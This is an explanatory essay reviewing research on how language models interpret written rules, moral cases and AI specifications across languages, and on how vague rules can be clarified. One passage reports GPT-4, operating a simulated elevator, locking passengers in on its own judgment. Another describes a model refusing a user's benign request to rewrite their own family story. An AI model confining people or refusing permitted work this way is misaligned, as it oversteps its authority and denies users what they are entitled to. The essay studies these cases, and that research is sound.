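A model that reasons before answering may read a case in one language and reason in another. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separated the two for English and Chinese, using 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. In one example, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English but sided with them in Chinese.

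The experiment had four steps:

1. Translate every story, so that each exists in English and Chinese.
2. Give a model each version twice, once with an instruction to reason in English and once with an instruction to reason in Chinese.
3. Record whether the model says that the person telling the story behaved wrongly.
4. Compare the share of "wrong" verdicts when only one of the two languages changes.

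Let $Y_{sr}$ be the share of "wrong" verdicts when the story is in language $s$ and the reasoning in language $r$, with $E$ for English and $C$ for Chinese. The two effects are

$$\Delta_{\text{story}} = \frac{|Y_{CE}-Y_{EE}|+|Y_{CC}-Y_{EC}|}{2}$$

and

$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} = \frac{|Y_{EC}-Y_{EE}|+|Y_{CC}-Y_{CE}|}{2}.$$

An ordinary test compares only $Y_{EE}$ with $Y_{CC}$, so it can't separate the effects. Nine models completed all four combinations, and the table gives their average effects in percentage points.

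| Stories | Changing the story's language | Changing the reasoning language |
|---|---|---|
| From Reddit | 3.46 | 7.16 |
| From the Chinese collection | 3.34 | 6.88 |

Changing the reasoning language shifted the share of "wrong" verdicts about twice as much as changing the story's language did. On the Reddit stories, however, the two changes reversed roughly equal numbers of individual verdicts for every model. On the Chinese stories, changing the reasoning language reversed between 0.56 and 1.08 times as many verdicts as changing the story's language, depending on the model.

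Both findings can be true because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that changing the story's language turns 10 verdicts in 100 from "wrong" to "not wrong" and seven the other way. The share of "wrong" verdicts falls by only three points, although 17 verdicts change. If changing the reasoning language turns 12 from "wrong" to "not wrong" and five the other way, the share falls by seven points, again with 17 reversals. The reasoning language matters more for overall strictness, but both languages matter for individual cases.

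It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from language itself. Models were told to act as a native speaker, so they may have been playing a role. Telling them to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect without removing it. The Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. When told to reason in English, some models kept reasoning in Chinese. Among those that mostly complied, the ratio for the Chinese stories fell from about 2.1 to 1.6.

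Models were generally more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese. The moral considerations that best predicted their verdicts still ranked in nearly the same order across all four combinations of story and reasoning language, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Language therefore seems to affect how strict the models are more than which values they apply. Li and colleagues point out that people also tend to judge more leniently in a second language, so the models may have learned the shift from people. That tendency also makes bilingual people an imperfect control for culture.

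### One rule in several languages

The moral stories came without a written rule, but *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* gave six models rules for judging Korean support conversations, with each rule written in both Korean and English. One of the 12 requirements was that a counsellor must ask about the client's situation before giving advice. Changing the rule's language changed a model's verdict in 10.8% of cases when the requirement was a plain positive sentence, and in 15.0% to 15.7% when it contained a negation, condition or exception. Some of these changes were random, since the models sometimes changed their verdicts even when the rule stayed the same.

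Without judgments from Korean and English speakers, we can't sort most of the changes into the three kinds, but some were clearly errors. One Korean requirement was, in effect, that the counsellor must not finish without summarising. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised, but then ruled that this broke the requirement. It gave the right verdict when the same requirement was written in Korean without a negation. Differences in vocabulary or culture can't explain this error. Claude had drafted all the rules and no person had reviewed them, so unnatural Korean may have contributed to such mistakes.

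Low-resource languages have larger gaps. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models detect violations of AI safety policies. Experts in six African countries wrote questions, and models then wrote policies for answering them, along with conversations that obeyed or broke each policy. The researchers translated everything into ten African languages. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, including the average of the seven general-purpose models.

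| Model | Both in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven | 97.5 | 79.9 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.2 | 80.3 | 64.6 |

Most of the drop in accuracy came from translating the conversation, and translating the policy as well lowered accuracy further for six of the seven models. An organisation might get more accurate verdicts by leaving its policy in English, but local staff would find it harder to check the policy the model was applying. Part of the drop may come from Google Translate, which produced the translations. Native speakers checked samples in only four languages, and the correct answer for each conversation was decided in English.

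A company can also enforce a policy unevenly through the software around a model. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) found that Microsoft's Copilot moderated 93% of prompts about the European Union election in English but only 23% in Greek. For the US election, the rates were 96% in English and 20% in German. These gaps are too large to be explained by differences in what "election" means in each language. The low rate in German also shows that uneven enforcement can affect languages with plenty of training text.

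Language effects are sometimes small. In *LEXam* (2025), four models marked law exam answers much as experts did, in both English and German. The models differed most from the experts where the experts disagreed among themselves. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss ballot questions to models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 answered 97.9% of the questions the same way in all four languages, but Mistral did so for only 50%. These answers are political opinions, not applications of a rule. Swiss language regions also sometimes vote differently, so GPT-5.4's consistency doesn't mean it matched the voters in each region.

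Some figures for consistency across languages look alarming partly because of the measure used. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five older models grade correct answers in up to 25 languages. Average agreement across languages was about 0.3 by Fleiss' kappa, which can look low when one answer dominates. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and gave the same verdict in two languages about 96% of the time, but its kappa was 0.14. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) compared the judge model Jev with GPT-6.1 in 23 languages and found that Jev was slightly less consistent in most languages, with a larger gap in most low-resource ones.

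### From moral verdicts to written rules

The weakness in low-resource languages probably carries over from moral judgments to rules, since Abdullahi and colleagues found it with written policies. The leniency that Li and colleagues observed is less certain to carry over. A model has little room to be lenient when a rule caps hotel bills at £150, but it has to set the threshold itself when a rule allows "reasonable" bills. The reasoning language might therefore matter more for standards than for precise rules, though nobody seems to have tested this.

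Moral studies may also understate the problem of translation. Slightly rewording a story about a paternity test will usually leave the moral question much the same, but a verdict about a shirt can depend on whether the translator wrote *siniy* (dark blue) or *goluboy* (light blue). A direct test would vary the languages of the rule, the case and the reasoning separately, which gives eight combinations for English and Russian. It would use a series of shirts from dark to light blue and have native speakers of both languages judge each one.

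## Rules written for AI systems themselves

The companies that build language models also write rules for them. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution. Both use ordinary language, including vague words such as "harmful" and "objective", and models often apply them. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* describes Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, in which a model criticises and rewrites answers using a randomly chosen principle. A model then judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and developers train on those judgments, so one model's reading of "harmful" can shape how another model behaves.

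The same researchers had GPT-4 operate an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. A passenger told GPT-4 about a lockdown against a deadly virus, so when a couple later asked for the lobby, it locked them in. It then released them, reasoning that keeping them there would do more harm than good. Asimov's laws can support either decision, depending on what counts as harm.

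### Vague terms, conflicts and gaps

Suppose a pharmacy gives its chatbot two rules: never give medical advice, and answer every question a customer asks. Two people who check the chatbot's replies could disagree for three reasons.

- A rule contains a vague term. "Take this tablet with food" may or may not be medical advice.
- Two rules conflict. If a customer asks how much of a medicine to give a child, any useful answer is medical advice and any refusal breaks the second rule.
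- No rule covers the case. A customer might tell the chatbot to order tablets in a neighbour's name, which involves neither advice nor a question.

A definition could settle whether the remark about food is advice, and a priority order could settle what to do about the child. The neighbour's tablets need a new rule. But real disputes often mix these problems. For example, if the pharmacy's definition of medical advice excluded doses printed on the packet, the conflict over the child might disappear.

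### Twelve models and three judges

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models write a request for each pair that brought the two values into conflict. They also added versions in which the user leaned towards one of the values. In one scenario, a user wants a paragraph telling the company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered the requests, and the researchers scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The models diverged markedly in more than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios.

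The researchers then had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. A majority of the judges found fault with all five answers in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues argue that when the answers differ but all fail, the rules are probably at fault, since clear and compatible rules should allow at least one of them. In some cases, for instance, answering broke a safety rule and refusing broke the rule to "assume best intentions". Their argument is plausible, but the models could also make different mistakes because a question is hard.

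In 17.9% of the scenarios with strong disagreement, all five answers were judged to comply with the Model Spec. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every model refused, but only some suggested lawful ways to stay safe. Zhang and colleagues see such differences as a sign that the Model Spec lacks detail. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a rule can allow both better and worse ways of complying.

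#### What a kappa of 0.42 means

The three judges often disagreed. Of 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Two judges gave the same verdict on 67.5% to 76.8% of answers, depending on the pair, with an average of about 72%.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this in the same way as Cohen's kappa, but works for more than two judges. If $p$ is the share of all verdicts that are flags, two verdicts drawn at random agree with probability

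$$P_e = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Here $p$ is about 0.40, so $P_e$ is 0.52. The average agreement between pairs of judges is 0.7225, so kappa is $(0.7225-0.52)/(1-0.52)$, or 0.42. The judges achieved 42% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

Claude was stricter than the others, but that explains only part of the disagreement. If Claude had flagged everything o3 flagged and more, the two would have differed on 12.6% of answers, the gap between their flagging rates. They actually differed on 32.5%. These figures imply that Claude alone flagged about 22.5% of the answers and o3 alone flagged about 10%, so adjusting Claude's strictness would not have reconciled them.

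In one of the disputes the researchers describe, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The curriculum contained no false statements, so o3 accepted it, but Claude considered the omissions a breach of factual accuracy, which makes this a dispute over a vague term. In another, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model refused. Gemini defended the refusal under a principle that lets a model push back when a request harms the user's interests. Claude objected because another principle lets users have their own material rewritten, so this dispute is closer to a conflict between principles.

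Zhang and colleagues built their scenarios to create conflicts, so the 0.42 reflects more than vagueness, and it does not measure how often judges would disagree about ordinary requests.

#### Indecision and disagreement

Counting "ambiguous" as a flag also merges a judge who can't decide with one who is sure that the answer breaks a rule. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, offer a way to separate them. They ask each person whether a policy permits a case and also whether it prohibits the case. The person's score $x_k$ is 1 if both answers point to "permitted", 0 if both point to "prohibited", and 0.5 if they point in different directions. With $\ell$ people, an average score of $\bar{x}$ and a variance of $s^2$, the total disagreement is

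$$4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x}) = \frac{4}{\ell}\sum_k x_k(1-x_k) + 4s^2.$$

The first term on the right measures indecision within each person, and the second measures disagreement between people. If ten people all score 0.5, the total is 1 and comes entirely from indecision. If five score 0 and five score 1, the total is still 1 but comes entirely from disagreement. This could help find gaps in a set of rules, because a reader may say that a rule neither permits nor prohibits a case. For example, a school rule against using AI for homework doesn't clearly permit or prohibit using it to revise.

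Models often decline to choose between values when they are allowed to. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "depends" or "equal preference" when comparing two values in the abstract. Every model gave one of these answers in at least 48% of comparisons.

The choice of judge also affects compliance scores. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested models against OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, along with several laws and policies, and rescored the stored answers with two other judges. The models' ranking stayed the same, but a single model's score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a test can therefore show which model complies best, but it can't reliably show whether that model complies often enough. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) similarly concludes that how accurately written principles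 reproduce people's preferences depends on the model applying them as well as on the text. Dong and colleagues report that different models applying the same principles in that study agreed only 73% of the time.

### Borrowing canons from the courts

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* tested 56 rules adapted from an earlier version of Claude's constitution one at a time, which prevents conflicts between rules. Five open models judged whether replies in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one judge disagreed in more than 85% of them.

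Vagueness may not explain all of this, because most conversations have little to do with humanity's benefit. If the reply is a pancake recipe, for example, it is unclear whether the rule applies, but the judges still have to give a verdict.

The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If a share $q$ of the judges say that a reply complies and the rest say it doesn't, the entropy is

$$H = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

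With twelve judges, a unanimous verdict gives 0, an 11-to-1 split gives 0.41 and an even split gives 1.

Their first remedy imitates the canons of interpretation, the conventional guidelines judges use to read legal texts. The researchers wrote twelve prompts, each describing one strategy. One describes a narrow reading close to the text, another describes a broad reading that serves the rule's purpose, and the other ten adapt more specific canons. Under the omitted-case canon, for instance, a reader does not extend a rule to matters it leaves out, and so resolves every gap the same way.

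All five models then applied the same strategy to the five rules that had divided them most, using 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models received no strategy, so the strategies generally helped, though how much depended on the rule. Many strategies reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few reduced it for the rule about humanity's benefit.

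However, the verdict that judges agree on can depend on which strategy they share. If they all read "harm" broadly, they may all condemn a reply that they would accept under a narrow reading. The canons therefore make verdicts more predictable only after someone has chosen a strategy, and the experiment does not show which strategy to prefer.

### Rewriting the rules

The second remedy changes the rule and leaves the judges alone. In its simpler version, the procedure works like this:

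1. One model judges conversations twelve times, using a different interpretive strategy each time.
2. A second model sees a few of the conversations that caused most disagreement and proposes ten revisions of the rule.
3. The program keeps the revision that produces the least disagreement on a separate set of difficult conversations.
4. The process repeats until a round improves the entropy by less than 0.01, or for at most ten rounds.

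Another version trained the rewriting model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reducing disagreement and a penalty for each character changed. The table shows the best revisions of five disputed rules, in shortened form, with the average entropy on 5,000 new conversations.

| A response originally had to | After revision it had to | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
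| Respect everyone's privacy and property rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Entropy fell by between 72% and 95%. For the rule about overall threats, the drop is like having one dissenter out of twelve in about 8% of conversations instead of in all of them.

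These are large improvements, but the first three revisions replace a duty to do something with a duty not to do something. Judges can disagree about whether a pancake recipe satisfies the original rule, since it does nothing to oppose torture, but it plainly satisfies the revised one because it doesn't promote torture. Much of the improvement could therefore come from conversations unrelated to torture. Repeating the test on conversations about torture would show how much vagueness remains.

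Most of the seven people who checked these revisions found no substantial change in meaning. But a neutral description of slavery clearly satisfies the revised rule and arguably breaks the original. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of change can shift the meaning. Penalising changed characters only partly prevents this, because adding "not" reverses a rule and changes only three letters. It is also unclear why "prioritise" should be more precise than "minimise". All twelve interpreters were the same model, so the new wording may simply suit that model.

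#### Whole lists of rules

A real specification contains dozens of rules, and a model may read one differently when it sees the others. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec. In one scenario, an assistant says that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks. When Claude Haiku 5.5 saw only a rule against regulated advice, it judged that the assistant had broken it, but it found no violation when it saw the whole list.

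The researchers treated a violation of any single rule as a violation of the list. The six judges' verdicts on the list contradicted their verdicts on individual rules in roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57. Some increase is unavoidable because small errors accumulate. If a judge wrongly finds a violation of a single rule 2% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm across 57 independent verdicts is $1-0.98^{57}$, or about 68%.

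When Liao and colleagues compared verdicts on the same rule shown alone and in the full list, almost all the shifts were towards finding fewer violations with the full list. Random errors alone would not make judges systematically more lenient. This leniency may be sensible for a rule such as "Be creative", since someone who sees only that rule might fault a good answer about tax for being dull. It is more worrying for a rule that forbids a model to act outside an agreed scope.

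Making the judges write a verdict on every rule before their overall verdict reduced contradictions for three models but increased them for two. Training one model, Gemma-4-31B, to match its separate verdicts worked better, cutting its contradiction rate from 71% to 38%. The researchers also used a program to rewrite the list of rules. The two best versions removed contradictions in 17.8% and 21.4% of scenarios and created new ones in 4.0%.

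Both rewritten lists added an explicit order of priority and some exemptions. A priority order doesn't clarify vague terms, so its apparent benefit suggests that unresolved conflicts between rules caused some of the trouble. But a model may not follow stated priorities. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of 16 values in its prompt, and this did not reliably make its choices match the ranking.

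### Agreement without accuracy

Judges can agree and still be wrong. Accuracy is easier to define here than in the bicycle case, because the developer who wrote a rule can say what they meant by it. But the rewriting experiments rewarded agreement among models, not agreement with the developer. The paper that presents the five rewritten rules acknowledges that its method does not guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent.

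Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether the two kinds of agreement rise together. Five models from three companies scored news summaries, medical conversations and chat replies against written criteria. The researchers identified the clauses that divided the models most and had one of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite them without seeing any human ratings. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

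For news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the models by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rewriting the other clauses produced little of this gain. Agreement with human experts, measured by rank correlation, did not detectably change (estimated difference −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement met the standards for improvement that the researchers had set in advance.

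More agreement can make a panel less accurate. Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors. Their majority verdict is right about 84% of the time, because the others often outvote a mistaken judge. If new wording makes all five always agree, but each is still right 70% of the time, the panel is also right only 70% of the time. In Han and Kim's experiment, the panel's combined scores were slightly further from human ratings after the disputed clauses were rewritten than after the control rewriting. This happened on all three datasets, but the differences could be due to chance.

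Nakamura and colleagues' revised codebook for political texts, by contrast, brought most of the recent models closer to the human coders. The coders had written the codebook, so it could include how they wanted difficult cases treated. Han and Kim's rewriting model had only the five judges' disagreements and reasons, including its own. Clearer wording seems more likely to improve accuracy when it includes information from the people whose judgment the model is supposed to match.

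### Concepts that a description may not convey

Even people who know exactly what they mean may struggle to put it into words. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested how well descriptions pass concepts between models. They used 1,270 concepts from fields such as humour, creative writing and peer review. Each test had four steps:

1. A sender model reads a description, such as "the joke ends with a surprise", and labels texts "yes" or "no" accordingly.
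2. A receiver model sees the labelled texts without the description and writes its own description of the concept.
3. The sender applies both descriptions to new texts.
4. The researchers measure how much one set of labels reveals about the other.

The measure is called mutual information. If half the texts get each label, two identical sets of labels score 1 bit. Sets that match on 90% of the texts score 0.53 bits if the mismatches are split evenly between the two labels, and unrelated sets score 0.

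The researchers searched for the best description of each concept and tested 14 models with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters. Their standard for comparison was simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. Models already handled 321 concepts about as well as those rules. On another 884, scores were still rising with the models' capability. Scores on the remaining 65 seemed to level off below the standard, and GPT-5.6, a much more capable model, also fell short on all of them.

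Concepts involving identity and social groups, such as a comedian's voice, were unusually common among the 65. People can agree on many of these concepts. The researchers found earlier studies of human agreement on 37 of them, and people agreed at least moderately on 28. For example, trained annotators agreed fairly well about whom a dark-humour meme targets, with a kappa of 0.72.

Models can also convey a concept to one another even when people dispute what it covers. People agreed poorly on 53% of the other concepts with human studies, including whether a news text is free from bias. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong rule can score well on their test if both models apply it consistently.

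A low score is also hard to interpret, because the sender may have understood the description perfectly while the receiver inferred the wrong concept from the labels. Adding examples to the descriptions barely helped in a separate test of 449 concepts, which counts against the idea that drafters can use examples to convey what they can't define. None of the concepts was a rule for an AI system, but rules against hateful jokes also depend on who is speaking and about whom, so longer definitions may not be enough for them.

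Helpfulness may also be hard to capture in written rules. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) had models turn 20 human choices between answers into written instructions. The instructions worked well in several specialised fields, but for general helpfulness they scored only 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Adjusting a model's weights with about 1,000 choices scored 0.70. The extra data may explain some of the gap, but the researchers suspect that preferences about so many kinds of request don't fit into a short list of rules.

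### The case for leaving a term open

A perfectly clear rewrite could still be a mistake if nobody with the right to settle the question had settled it. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT to find library books depicting "sex acts", which a state law prohibited. The Bible is a borderline case, but a plain "yes" or "no" hides that fact from the school. Their argument, which applies to vague terms as well as ambiguous ones, runs roughly as follows:

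1. Some terms, such as "harmful", allow several reasonable readings.
2. Choosing among those readings requires a value judgment.
3. Courts and other institutions make such choices through procedures that identify who decided and let people object.
4. A model usually makes the choice without such a procedure, and its verdict looks like a neutral application of the rule.
5. Making models agree on one reading therefore leaves the problem in place, and may hide it.

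Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply this to the five judges who disagreed about humanity's benefit. They regard the disagreement as a sign that reasonable people differ, not as noise to remove. In their view, complete agreement might have been more troubling, because it would have suggested that only one reading was correct.

The argument is convincing about who should decide, but it gives less support for leaving a term vague. If the pharmacy doesn't define "medical advice", the chatbot still has to interpret the term in every conversation, where few people will notice how it does so. Two customers with the same question may then get different answers, and neither has a say in what the rule means. If the pharmacy published a definition, customers could at least object to it.

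Gur-Arieh and colleagues also argue that open wording can hold a coalition together, because people with different aims can support the same phrase. Dong and colleagues looked for this effect in two large public discussions, using models to simulate people interpreting each statement. More ambiguous statements did not attract broader support, and they seemed to weaken strong agreement more than they won over opponents. This evidence is limited because supporting a comment in an online discussion differs from negotiating an agreement about rules for AI.

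The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to pick one reading to be useful. The researchers who proposed canons and rewriting accept that vague rules can adapt to new circumstances, but think such rules are risky without the safeguards that courts provide. Under both positions, a developer can use models to find disputed wording, as long as accountable people decide what it should mean, publish their reasons and hear objections.

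The value of consistency therefore depends on the question. A pharmacy has good reason to insist on one answer about a child's dose, because medical evidence can show which answers are dangerous. Whether a film is "appropriate" for a child depends partly on the family's values, so a chatbot can describe what the film contains and let the parents decide. A model that judges answers for training can't leave the decision to someone else, because training requires a score. It could still refer cases to the people responsible for the rule when several judges disagree, though Han and Kim's results suggest that those people should also check some cases on which every judge agrees.
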